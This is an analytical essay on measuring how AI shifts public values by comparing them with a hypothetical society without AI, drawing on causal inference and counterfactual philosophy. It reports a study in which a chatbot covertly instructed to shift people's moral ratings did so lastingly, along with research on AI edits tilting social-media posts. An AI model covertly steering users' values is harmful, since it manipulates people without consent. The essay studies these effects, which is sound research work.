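# Judging value change against a society without AI

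## Why compare public values with those of a society without AI?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want. It requires an alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or rules that developers build a system to follow. Engineers at a handful of companies have no special claim to choose values for everybody else, so many researchers want the target to come from the public. Developers can hold consultations, run surveys, or collect preference data, for instance by asking people which of two chatbot answers is better. But the people they ask also use AI. If conversations with chatbots change what people think is good or important, a developer who surveys them is partly measuring the effect of earlier systems, and a new system can end up aligned with values that AI helped to produce.

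One proposed remedy is to compare the values people hold now with the values they would have held if AI had not existed. Changes that would have happened anyway don't count against AI, but any that depended on it should be examined more closely before anyone builds them into the next system.

### A loop between systems and the public

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, details this weakness in social choice ethics, which covers any scheme that takes a system's values from an aggregate of individuals' values. Designers of such a scheme must decide who counts as a member of society (standing), how to find out what each member values (measurement) and how to combine the results (aggregation). They cannot make these decisions by asking the public, which Baum calls circular reasoning, because the public has no single answer until the decisions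 have been made.

People can influence even a well-designed scheme by changing the values it collects. In Baum's starkest example, someone wants an AI system to adopt a certain ethical view and kills everyone who holds a different one. A system that follows the values of all living people would then adopt the survivors' view, just as its designers intended. Propaganda and forced assimilation can also change the public's values, though less permanently. But Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics, and thinks such teaching is generally good. So the fact that someone changed the public's values does little to show whether the change was bad.

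Baum had in mind people who influence the public in order to influence a machine, and noted in 2024 that the few systems built on social choice were used mainly for research. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes how the loop can also arise unintentionally, through ordinary personalisation. A system learns someone's preferences and adapts to them, the adapted system influences what the person does, and the new behaviour influences what they prefer. The same could happen to a whole population if a developer surveyed the public, trained a system on the results and released it, and users' opinions then drifted towards the views in its output. The next survey would show closer agreement between the public and the system, and a developer who measures alignment as agreement would record an improvement, although only the public's opinions had changed.

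Baum concluded that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good manipulations from bad ones, and that this standard cannot itself come from aggregate values. Baum instead offers an ethics that does not rest on public values at all. The values of a society without AI seem an attractive middle way, since they would still be the public's and no AI system could have influenced them.

Baum uses a similar baseline, a world in which the genocide of Indigenous peoples did not occur. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity in that world, and because they tend to give more weight to nonhumans and future generations, aggregate values would probably lean further that way. Imported diseases make the population of this "counterfactual no-genocide world" hard to quantify, but Baum treats the direction of the difference as clear. The case suits this kind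 of reasoning because the genocide affected aggregate values mainly by changing how many people are alive to hold a view. AI mostly affects the views of people who would be alive either way, and the direction of that effect is much harder to guess.

### The comparison in an everyday case

Suppose a town builds a network of cycle lanes. Before the work starts, 40 percent of residents think streets should give bicycles priority over cars. Five years later, 60 percent think so.

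These percentages describe public values, meaning what the members of a society consider good, right or important. The term refers to the spread of views across people rather than a single view held by "the town". The lanes may not have caused the whole 20-point rise in support, because petrol also became expensive in those five years. Suppose that support would have reached 50 percent without any lanes. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. The town as it would have been without the lanes is the but-for world, the world without one specified cause. A baseline is the state or course of events one measures a change against, and here it could be either the old survey or the but-for world. The change is 20 points measured from the old survey but 10 points measured from the but-for world, and the lanes caused only those 10.

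For AI the same subtraction reads:

effect of AI = V(actual) − V(no AI)

V stands for public values at a given date, which is the same in both terms. The minus sign is a little loose because V is a distribution. Thousands of residents could swap sides on the bicycle question without changing the percentages, so comparing totals can miss much of the change.

The second term, V(no AI), cannot be observed, since the society it describes is hypothetical and cannot be polled. An old survey is no substitute, because wars, prices and new generations would have changed public opinion since it was taken, even without AI. Any figure for V(no AI) is therefore an estimate that depends on assumptions about how a society without AI would have developed.

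### What a baseline could be for

People may want a baseline for different purposes. The least demanding is detecting whether values changed at all. For this, the town needs only its old survey, provided it asks a comparable sample the same questions again.

Attribution is the job of saying how much of the change AI caused. This takes the but-for world, or some stand-in for it.

A developer also has to judge whether the change should count, and so whether to follow the new values, discount them or look further into where they came from. The same 10-point shift towards bicycles would mean something different if residents had tried the lanes and liked them than if a cycle-hire firm had put up posters with false accident figures. But causes alone do not decide this. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates preference change from permissible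 preference change, and both from outright manipulation. Baum suggests several possible grounds for calling a manipulation good or bad, none of which measures distance from a world without AI: whether an existing social choice process supports it, whether it improves the choice of who counts and how, and whether some independent ethical theory approves of it.

Some recent work judges value change partly by distance. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) limits how far a system may shift a person's preferences. It measures the distance at each moment between the preferences expected under the system's actual policy and those expected under a baseline policy, which represents how the person would otherwise have developed. The total distance over a period is capped at a budget B, and the shift in any single step at δ_max. These limits leave room for ordinary change and catch large or sudden shifts.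 They also make the verdict depend heavily on the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that culture and stage of development affect which baseline is appropriate. The baseline policy could also be a more cautious version of the same system rather than the absence of AI.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others feared bias, though they named biases in opposite political directions. Developers might use preference data like these, which come from a year when AI was already very widely used.

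### Evidence that AI moves values

The clearest demonstration, though the least like everyday use, is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight wrongful acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had covert instructions to shift the rating, downwards if it had been above 5 and upwards if below. For the other four, the control, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts once more. The chatbot had pushed 26 of these 47 in both directions, upwards on some acts and downwards on others. The mean ratings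 for those 26 were as follows.

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 3.192 | 4.442 | 4.673 |
| More lenient judgement | 7.494 | 7.100 | 6.968 |
| None (control) | 5.404 | 5.404 | 5.365 |

Participants did not find the persuasive chatbot more convincing or less likeable than the neutral one. Their views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

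The sample is small, and the researchers picked acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, which left room for the ratings to shift. Most importantly, the experiment doesn't show that chatbots shift moral judgements in normal use, only that one can when somebody instructs it to.

The two-week figures are harder to interpret because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one next time (regression to the mean). In this design, that would shift ratings in the same direction as the persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for it by splitting the control acts into those with high and those with low first ratings. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over five minutes, so the immediate effect stands. But over the following two weeks, the high control ratings fell without any persuasion, so part of the lenient shift in the last column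 would probably have happened anyway. Even in a laboratory, someone's earlier rating is a poor guide to the rating they would have given later without the persuasion.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) examined how people's values shift after talking to chatbots instructed not to advocate values or recommend a decision. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice for strangers facing real dilemmas between personal interests and obligations to others. Three groups first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The participants then filled in a standard questionnaire on value priorities, with answers from 1 to 6. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points, mostly because they gave more weight to self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and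 power. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

The control group in this experiment also read AI-written text, a fixed summary of considerations from the same three models. The result is therefore the effect of conversing with AI beyond that of reading its output, and the conversations also took several minutes longer. Any effect the summary had on people's priorities is present in both groups and drops out of the comparison. The figure could overstate or understate the effect of AI relative to no AI.

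Even a shift that fades within the hour could affect preference data collected inside a chat product, because the developer would be asking people while the shift is present. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may also renew the shift every day, though neither experiment tested that. All three chatbots moved people in much the same direction, so the shifts would not cancel out in a large survey as random ones tend to. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* that because most users rely on a few systems, an update to one of them could move many people's beliefs the same way at once, but they did not measure this.

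AI can also reach people who never open a chatbot, through what others post. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The edits tilted the posts anyway. One model, Google's Gemma, pushed posts from one dataset towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. The researchers then built a mathematical model of what happens when such edits pass through a social network. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and person i updates theirs at each step by the rule

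x_i(t+1) = λ_i · x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) · Σ_j W_ij · f(x_j(t))

Here x_i(0) is the person's innate opinion, λ_i is their stubbornness, W_ij is person j's influence on them, and f is what the AI does to an opinion as it passes from one person to another. If f changes nothing, the equation describes a society without AI mediation.

In the simplest version, f pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν, so that f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν. When everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the average one-off tilt of the edits multiplied by

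(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose λ = 0.3, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.75, and the average innate opinion is 0.45, slightly against. The edits tilt opinions by only 0.03 on average, but the multiplier is about 1.9, so average opinion settles near 0.51, slightly in favour. This small tilt reverses the majority view because people respond to tilted posts and an AI then tilts their responses. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60 percent of users letting the AI edit their posts on abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off tilt.

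This is the only place in the evidence where anyone computes V(actual) minus V(no AI) exactly. The researchers could do so because they set V(no AI) themselves, drawing innate opinions at random and keeping them fixed for the whole run. No record exists of what real people would think if AI had never reached them, and events would have changed their opinions even without AI. The multiplier shows how much small biases could grow under the model's assumptions about influence, but it doesn't measure how far opinion on abortion has actually moved.

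AI chatbots reach a very large number of people. According to the research firm Sacra, an OpenAI product lead put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users on November 2, 2026, up from 900 million in late February (CTV News). If every user were a separate person, that would be about one in seven people worldwide. The true share is probably lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports from Google's results that its Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier.

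### Questions about the missing term

The comparison depends on V(no AI), and it is far from clear what that means. "No AI" might mean a world without chatbots, or one that also lacks the recommendation systems that were sorting people's news and videos years earlier, and there is no reason to expect the same values in both. Even once someone has picked a world, there may be no fact about what its people would have thought, especially on questions that only arose because of AI. The population would also be somewhat different, because a technology that a billion people use affects who meets whom, and so in time which children are born.

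It is also hard to estimate what a society without AI would value. The natural method is to study people who do not use AI, but they live among people who do and read what those people write. Even if someone produced a reliable estimate, it is unclear why that society's values should count for more than the ones people actually hold. Its members would have escaped the influence of AI, which is the reason for asking about them, but they would also have missed anything true that people learned from it.

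## Which world without AI is meant?

The phrase "without AI" specifies only what a world lacks. Estimating V(no AI), the values of that world's public, requires deciding which AI systems are missing and why, when that world starts to differ from the actual one, and what else stays the same. People can reasonably make these choices differently, in which case they are comparing the present with different societies.

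### Four choices

The narrowest version of a world without AI removes only chatbots. People would still see posts and videos that ranking software picked for them and use machine translation. A broader version removes all deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, which is used in chatbots, speech recognition, modern translation and much of the ranking on large platforms. The broadest version also removes older recommender systems, such as those online shops were using by the late 1990s.

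Different kinds of AI system probably affect values in different ways. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, regard personal assistants as a qualitatively different risk from recommender systems, because assistants generate information and put it in context. Researchers can also easily choose which AI to remove without noticing that they have made a choice. The society without AI in Tsirtsis and colleagues' network model lacks only AI editing. It keeps the same pattern of influence between people, and on a real platform ranking software helps determine that pattern, so this society may still contain plenty of other AI.

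The branch point is the date at which the imagined world starts to differ from the actual one. For chatbots it could be November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. For deep learning it could be 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A later branch point leaves less history to guess at but includes more of AI's past influence in the baseline. If the worlds separate in 2022, any effect that ranking software had on people's politics in the 2010s is present in both, so comparing them won't measure it.

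The branching date also has to suit the systems removed. If a world without recommender systems branches off in 2022, its people have suddenly lost those systems, and they may feel differently about them from people who never had them. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook, describes a similar mistake in medicine. Researchers who compare the death rates of obese and non-obese 40-year-olds are implicitly asking what would happen if the obese people became thinner overnight, which the book suggests would take massive liposuction. According to the book, even these researchers would probably reject the comparison if someone spelled it out.

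The comparison also depends on why the society has no AI. Suppose governments had banned large neural networks in 2015. Governments seldom ban a promising technology unless many voters or officials distrust it, so this society would probably be more cautious about technology in general. If its members cared more about safety and less about novelty than people do now, part of that difference would be a cause of AI's absence rather than a result of it.

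A society could lack AI for technical reasons, even if its public was not cautious about it. Neural networks might have stopped improving no matter how much data and computing power engineers gave them. But the public might then remember AI as a broken promise and trust technology companies less. A chip shortage could also have prevented AI, but it would have made phones and games consoles scarce too. If a war caused the shortage, the war would probably have changed values far more than the absence of chatbots.

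Philosophers of causation call an intervention fat-handed when it changes several variables at once. Psychologists often run into this problem. An experimenter who frightens people to study fear may also make them more alert, and can't easily measure how much fear and how much alertness the procedure produced. The ban, the technical failure and the chip shortage are all fat-handed, and each changes different things besides AI.

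One could instead imagine that AI is missing by a kind of miracle, with no cause that affects anything else. *Causal Inference* allows this, since an intervention can be clear enough to reason about even if nobody could carry it out. But one would still have to specify what else stays the same, because AI has affected jobs, economic growth and the media, and those in turn affect values. Someone who has never discussed values with a chatbot might value security more because AI made it hard to find a first job. The comparison leaves out this change if the imagined world has the same jobs and incomes as the actual one, but includes it if jobs and incomes develop as they would have without AI. A developer who worries that a product is persuading its users may want the change left out, while a historian would probably want it included.

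Something else would also have taken AI's place. The engineers and investors who built it would have built other things, perhaps better search engines or virtual reality headsets. People who now ask a chatbot whether to forgive a friend would have asked a relative, a priest, an internet forum or nobody. The same question arises in studies of exercise, where *Causal Inference* recommends specifying how people would otherwise spend the time, for example rehearsing with a band or watching television.

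### Obesity, poverty and versions of a treatment

Epidemiologists have argued about this problem for years over obesity. To say how many deaths obesity causes, they have to compare obese people with the same people at a lower weight. People can reach a lower weight through exercise, diet, surgery or smoking, which affect health differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, who argued in 2008 that the outcome at a lower weight is "too vague a concept" unless researchers say how people reach that weight. If they don't, any effect calculated from it is ill defined.

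*Causal Inference* illustrates the point with an imaginary patient, Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe he gains them because he exercises less, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In another he gains them because he eats more, and he has no fatal heart attack before 50. The question "what happens to Zeus if he gains 20 kilograms?" has two answers, and more medical data cannot settle which one applies unless someone specifies how he gains the weight.

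Social causes raise the same difficulty. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes a 1995 course on causal inference in which the teachers judged "the causal effect of child poverty" to be an ill-posed question. One could end a child's poverty by giving the family money or by moving the child to a richer family, and nobody would expect the two to have the same effect. The discussion led to a study of the effects of winning the lottery, which is a specific way of becoming richer.

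Statisticians say that such a treatment has multiple versions. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for the outcome a person would have under treatment a in version k. If a is surgery, k might be the surgeon. In the same notation, V(0, k) can stand for the values a society would hold if AI were absent in version k, where k includes the systems removed, the branch point, the reason and whatever stays fixed. The subtraction from the start of the inquiry then becomes

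effect of AI relative to version k = V(actual) − V(0, k)

and there are as many effects as there are versions.

In medicine, the untreated condition is often the easier one to define. Donated livers differ in quality, so a liver transplant has many versions, but *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that never receiving a transplant has only one. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that when the control condition has a single version, researchers can estimate how much a treatment changed outcomes for those who received it without knowing which version each person got, provided they have enough information about how treated and untreated people differ. With AI, the untreated condition is the harder one to define, because we can observe the society that received AI but there are competing versions of the society without it.

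When versions of a treatment differ, researchers usually average over them. If surgeons vary in skill, a hospital can still estimate the average effect of surgery, weighting each surgeon by the number of patients they treat. VanderWeele and Hernán show that ordinary estimates can often be read as averages of this kind even when nobody recorded the versions. There are no comparable societies where AI is missing in some because of a ban and in others because of a technical failure, so anyone who averages over worlds without AI has to make up the weights. Even when the weights are known, an average can mislead, because surgery may do better on average than the alternative while a rarely used version of the alternative would do better than surgery.

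### When vagueness does no harm

No description is complete, but most missing details don't matter. A study of running does not need to say whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park, because scientists agree that the direction makes no difference to health. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains the general requirement to anthropologists. Versions of what is being studied may differ as long as the differences do not meaningfully change the effect on the outcome.

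Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, uses an example from a 2016 article by Hernán to show how a question can become clear enough. "Does drinking water kill?" is too vague. It becomes clearer if we specify a swig from the Broad Street pump in London during the 1854 cholera outbreak, and compare that with drinking only from other pumps. We can also specify that the drinker does not start rehydration treatment if diarrhoea begins. Each of these details matters because changing it could change who dies. Details that don't affect who dies, such as which hand held the cup, can be left out.

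Whether a detail matters also depends on the outcome. How someone became obese matters for heart disease, but *Causal Inference* notes that it may not matter for whether an employer invites them to an interview after seeing their photograph. Similarly, some values might be much the same in every version of a world without AI, while trust in technology companies would probably differ between a world where AI was banned and one where it failed technically. Telling these cases apart takes knowledge of the subject, and experts can be wrong. *Causal Inference* says that we don't know whether a treatment is defined well enough.

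Some researchers think this demand goes too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that epidemiologists would have to stop treating obesity or high blood pressure as causes and could study only interventions. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* also rejects the idea that the effects of obesity are undefined until someone names a way to change it. According to Lundberg, the computer scientist Judea Pearl holds that a correct diagram of causes and effects already determines what an effect means. If smoking and exercise change both weight and the risk of death, they belong in the diagram as causes, and researchers can hold them constant while they study the effect of weight.

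These objections have some force, since it would be strange if nobody could say that AI had changed public values without first describing a ban in detail. But the two camps ask for much the same work here. One would list a cautious political culture as part of the version of AI's absence, and the other would draw it as a separate cause and say whether it stays constant. Either way, someone has to specify the political culture, which a bare reference to a world without AI does not do.

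### An example in which the sign changes

The vagueness matters because reasonable versions of the world without AI can lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI held values back or pushed them forward, as a simple model shows.

Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. In the simplest case there is one person. E is the set of values that would serve that person best in current conditions, V is the values they hold, and M is the assistant's model of those values. E drifts as the economy and technology change. The person learns from experience and moves towards E, but the assistant relies on what it learned about them in the past and pulls them back towards M. Meanwhile M slowly catches up with V. If each quantity is a single number, then

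rate of change of V = a(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = l(V − M)

where a is the strength of the assistant's pull, l is the assistant's learning rate and w is the person's. E moves at a constant speed v.

After a while the system settles, so that E, V and M all move at speed v and the distances between them stop changing. M can only move at speed v if l(V − M) = v, so the assistant trails the person by v/l. Putting this into the equation for V gives −a·v/l + w(E − V) = v, and therefore

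E − V = v(1 + a/l)/w

Without an assistant, the gap would be v/w, because learning takes time. The assistant multiplies this gap by 1 + a/l, so it adds more the harder it pulls and the more slowly it learns.

This example uses illustrative values of v = 0.001 per step, a = 0.3, l = 0.1 and w = 0.1, with everything starting at 0. The assistant multiplies the gap by four, to 0.04. After 500 steps E has reached 0.5, so the person's values are at 0.46.

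One way to remove AI is to set a to 0 and leave E unchanged. This is close to an inaction policy, under which the AI system does nothing. Tomašev and colleagues use this method to compare their users with a "free user". The gap shrinks to 0.01 and values reach 0.49, so by this comparison AI held values back by 0.03.

E stands for social, ecological and technological conditions, including AI. If AI has sped up changes in work or the media, E would have moved more slowly in a world that never had AI. Tomašev and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their equations allow it. If E moved at 0.0002 per step in that world, it would reach 0.1 after 500 steps, and values would trail it by 0.002.

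| World | Speed of E | Gap between E and values | Values after 500 steps | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, with assistant | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.46 | |
| No assistant, same E | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| No assistant, slower E | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.098 | +0.362 |

AI pushed values forward by a large amount relative to the world with the slower E. The actual world, where the person's values are 0.46, is the same in both comparisons, which differ only in what is held fixed.

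The sign of the effect changes long before the difference in E's speed is fivefold. The effect is zero if E would have moved at about 0.00094 per step without AI, because values would then also reach 0.46. So if AI accounts for more than about 6 percent of E's speed, it pushed values forward on balance. In this model, the answer can also depend on the date of the comparison. After 1,000 steps the threshold is only about 3 percent, because the assistant's drag stays the same size while the effect of a difference in speed accumulates.

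The effect on E could also be the opposite. In an extension of the model, E partly follows what the population already values, as laws and institutions tend to. When assistants hold people back, those people then hold back their institutions too, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. If institutions respond to the population's values at a rate of 0.05, and the other numbers stay as above, removing the assistant doubles the speed of E. Values would then move about twice as far in 500 steps as they do with AI.

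"Held back" and "pushed forward" describe only the direction of change here, not whether it is good or bad. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish helpful from harmful change. If changing conditions were eroding human rights protections, an assistant that anchored people to their earlier values might do some good.

### Admissible worlds

The admissible worlds are all the but-for worlds that fit a given description of AI's absence. An enormous number of worlds fit "no AI", and fewer fit "no chatbots after November 2022, because language models stopped improving, with incomes and other technologies free to develop as they would have". Each admissible world gives its own figure for the effect of AI, so a description usually produces a range.

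Adding detail narrows the range but also changes the question. *Causal Inference* warns that if researchers specify exactly how and when people gain weight, they are describing the effect of whatever they specified rather than the effect of obesity. Similarly, a comparison with a fully described AI ban in 2015 would show what that ban would have done, but people may have wanted to know more broadly what AI has done.

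One can sometimes keep the question broad and look for a robust verdict, a judgement about value change that holds in all, or nearly all, admissible worlds. This is a weaker requirement than the rule about running round the park, because the size of the effect can differ between worlds as long as the verdict is the same. In the worked example, suppose the description allows E to have moved at any speed from 0.0002 to 0.002 without AI. Whether AI pushed values forward then depends on which speed is chosen, so there is no robust verdict on that question. It is still a robust verdict that AI made people trail further behind their circumstances, because the gap is 0.04 with the assistant and would be at most 0.02 without it at any speed in that range.

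Real cases have no equations to rerun at a different speed, so it will be much harder to show that a verdict is robust. Even a full description of a single admissible world may not settle what its people would have valued.

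## Is there a fact about what people would have valued?

Suppose ten million people vote in a country's referendum on assisted dying, and Yes wins by 50.5 percent to 49.5. Many voters had discussed the question with a chatbot, so someone asks whether Yes would also have won without AI. Even if everyone agrees on when the world without AI branches off from ours and what else stays the same, there may be no true answer, because Yes would have lost if 50,001 of its voters had switched sides, and a scandal in the last week could have moved that many.

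This is a different problem from missing evidence. Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who explained the difference with two stories about a fair coin. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss the coin, and somebody runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Here there is little temptation to say that either is right. The referendum in the world without AI may be like the untossed coin, with no fact about how it would have turned out.

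### The closest worlds

Philosophers usually analyse counterfactuals with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), rejects this approach but grants that most philosophers accept it.

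A lot depends on what counts as similar. Kit Fine pointed out that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, yet a world where the button failed and life went on would look much more like ours. Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking the kinds of similarity. Avoiding big miracles, meaning large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, matters most. Matching the facts of our world exactly over as much of history as possible comes next, followed by avoiding small, local miracles. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. So the closest world where Nixon presses the button shares our history until shortly beforehand, departs from it through a small miracle, such as a few extra neurons firing, and then follows the usual laws, which lead to war.

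The low rank of approximate resemblance matters for AI because, if such resemblance counted heavily, the closest world without AI would be one whose public ended up with nearly the values people hold now, and AI would seem to have changed almost nothing. Hájek gives the example of a coin that is never tossed, wired to a doomsday machine that would destroy the world if the coin landed tails. A world where it lands heads is far more like ours than one where it lands tails, but that is no reason to think it would have landed heads if tossed. To avoid that conclusion, Lewis has to give approximate resemblance no weight at all.

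Stalnaker's account, from 1968, assumes that there is exactly one closest world. C is either true or false there, so either "if A, would C" or "if A, would not C" must be true. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle. With □→ for "would", it reads:

(A □→ C) or (A □→ not C)

Lewis rejected it because of cases like the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, they could both have been French or both Italian, and neither world seems closer to the actual one. In 1981 Stalnaker allowed for such ties. A counterfactual is then true if it is true whichever tied world we treat as the closest, false if it is false whichever we choose, and otherwise indeterminate.

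Suppose Yes wins in some of the closest worlds without AI and No wins in others. On Lewis's account, "Yes would have won" and "No would have won" are both false. On Stalnaker's, each is indeterminate, although it is true that one or the other would have won. On either account, a developer who hoped to follow the majority in the society without AI has no determinate majority to follow.

### Why close votes may not be special

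Hájek argues that most counterfactuals people use are false, including many that nobody would normally question. If an outcome was a matter of chance, it might have been otherwise, and saying that something might not have happened contradicts saying that it would have. No had a real chance of winning in the world without AI, so Yes might not have won there, and it is false that Yes would have won. The argument doesn't depend on the vote being close. According to quantum mechanics, someone who jumps has a minute chance of not coming down, so for Hájek even "if I jumped, I would come down" is false.

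A high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would have happened. Hájek tests this with a coin that has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads. If that chance is high enough to make it true that the coin would land heads on the first toss, the same holds for every later toss, so the coin would land heads on all of 100 million tosses. But the chance of that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the same rule implies that at least one toss would land tails. A higher threshold only increases the number of tosses needed to produce this contradiction.

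Another reply is that "might" expresses ignorance, so "No might have won" means only that, for all anyone knows, No would have won. This reading fits the stolen coin that had already landed, but it fits the untossed coin badly. Someone who knew everything about the untossed coin, including that the toss would be a matter of chance, could still say that it might have landed tails.

Determinism doesn't help much either. Even if the world's complete state at one time fixes everything afterwards, "without AI" does not specify the state of every voter's brain or the weather on polling day, and different states lead to different results. Hájek compares such descriptions to "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". That sentence seems false because Baghdad is not in Italy, and it still seems false if Naples, Venice and Florence are added to the list.

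### Attempts to keep a definite answer

Lewis answered some of these cases by appealing to quasi-miracles, which are remarkable coincidences that break no law but still make a world less similar to ours. A jumper never landing would be a quasi-miracle, so it doesn't happen in the closest worlds, and "I would come down" stays true. Hájek objects that what people find remarkable has no obvious place in an objective account of the world. A long history in which nothing remarkable happened would also be remarkable. Even if these objections fail, quasi-miracles can't settle the referendum, because No winning by a point would not be remarkable.

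Karen Lewis argues in *Elusive counterfactuals* that the truth of a counterfactual depends on context. In her lectures *Counterfactual Skepticism* (2019), she says it depends on which possibilities are relevant in the conversation. People discussing what would have happened if a mug had been dropped can ignore the possibility that it would tunnel to China, so "it would have fallen" is true. Hájek replies that people treat counterfactuals differently from other remarks that depend on context. Someone who says at a party that all the beer is in the fridge can stand by it later, even when the conversation has moved on to all the beer in the world. Someone who says that something would have fallen, and then learns about quantum tunnelling, feels some pressure to take it back.

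Context may still protect claims such as "without AI, most people would have thought murder wrong", which only far-fetched possibilities threaten. It gives less protection to claims about how the referendum would have gone, because anyone asking about that is already considering a win for No and can hardly set it aside as irrelevant.

In *Counterfactuals and Arbitrariness* (2014), Moritz Schulz keeps a definite answer in a different way, by proposing that a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in one arbitrarily selected world among the relevant ones. Andreas (2018), reviewing Schulz's later book *Counterfactuals and Probability*, explains the idea with a lottery of 1,000 tickets, one of which wins. Someone who didn't buy a ticket thinks, "Probably, if I had bought one, it would have lost." Under the usual analysis, "it would have lost" is certainly untrue because the ticket wins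 in one of the relevant worlds, and it is odd to call something probable when one knows it is untrue. If the truth depends on one selected world, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the ticket loses there, which matches how confident people are. When the relevant worlds are not equally likely, as with a loaded die, Schulz weights them by their chances.

There would then be a fact about whether Yes or No would have won the referendum, but nobody could discover it. Andreas sees a deeper problem. If the selection is real, anyone who knew it could also predict the actual future, including elections and the decay of atoms, which implies a hidden determinism. If it isn't real, and truth requires that a sentence hold on every possible selection, the lottery puzzle returns. Stefánsson (2017) is more willing to accept unobservable facts, and argues that basic facts about what would have happened,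 or "counterfacts", make ordinary counterfactuals true. Even if such facts exist, a developer could not consult them and would have to rely on the probability of each answer.

### From one answer to a distribution

It can be false that the coin would have landed heads and still true that it would have had a 50 percent chance of doing so. Hájek defines a probabilistic counterfactual that captures this:

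A □→ₚ C is true if and only if chₜ(C | A) = p

Here ch is the objective chance and t is a fork time, shortly but not too shortly before A, when things could have gone either way. A plain "would" is the special case where p is 1. For many everyday counterfactuals, p is just below 1, and Hájek compares them to "France is hexagonal", which is strictly false but close enough for most purposes.

The fork time plays the same role as the branch point in a similar method from Fernandes (2024), *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*. To judge whether C would have happened if A had, one rewinds the universe to a time when A had a reasonable probability of coming about, then takes the probability of C given A. This limits which dates can serve as the branch point for a world without AI. By 2022 so many companies and universities were working on language models that the absence of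 these models may no longer have had a reasonable probability. An earlier branch point fits the method better, but it leaves more years of chance events between the branch and the values in question.

Applied to public values, this turns the baseline into a distribution. A value profile describes public values at one date by giving the share of people who hold each view. An admissible world, as specified so far, is a starting point from which many histories could follow. Pₖ(v) is the chance that version k of the world without AI ends up with profile v. V(no AI) is then a range of profiles, each with its own chance, rather than a single profile to subtract from the actual one, so the effect of AI becomes a range too.

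Suppose the Yes share in the referendum without AI follows a bell curve with a mean of 50.5 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points. Yes then has about a 60 percent chance of winning, so the winner is quite uncertain. Public opinion is much less uncertain, because the Yes share has a better than 99 percent chance of landing between 45 and 56 percent. A one-point change can reverse the result while almost everybody's opinion stays the same, which is a good reason to describe public values by shares rather than by which side has the majority.

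A developer shouldn't treat a list of the most likely answer to each question as what the public would have valued. If the list has 20 independent answers, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The biased coin example shows the same effect on a larger scale. Real opinions are connected, so the figure would differ, but calculating it requires the probabilities of whole profiles rather than of separate opinions.

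### Two opinions in three worlds

A robust verdict has to hold in all, or nearly all, admissible worlds. Each of these worlds now has several possible outcomes, so "holds" needs a threshold. In this example, a verdict holds in a world if it has at least a 95 percent chance of being correct there.

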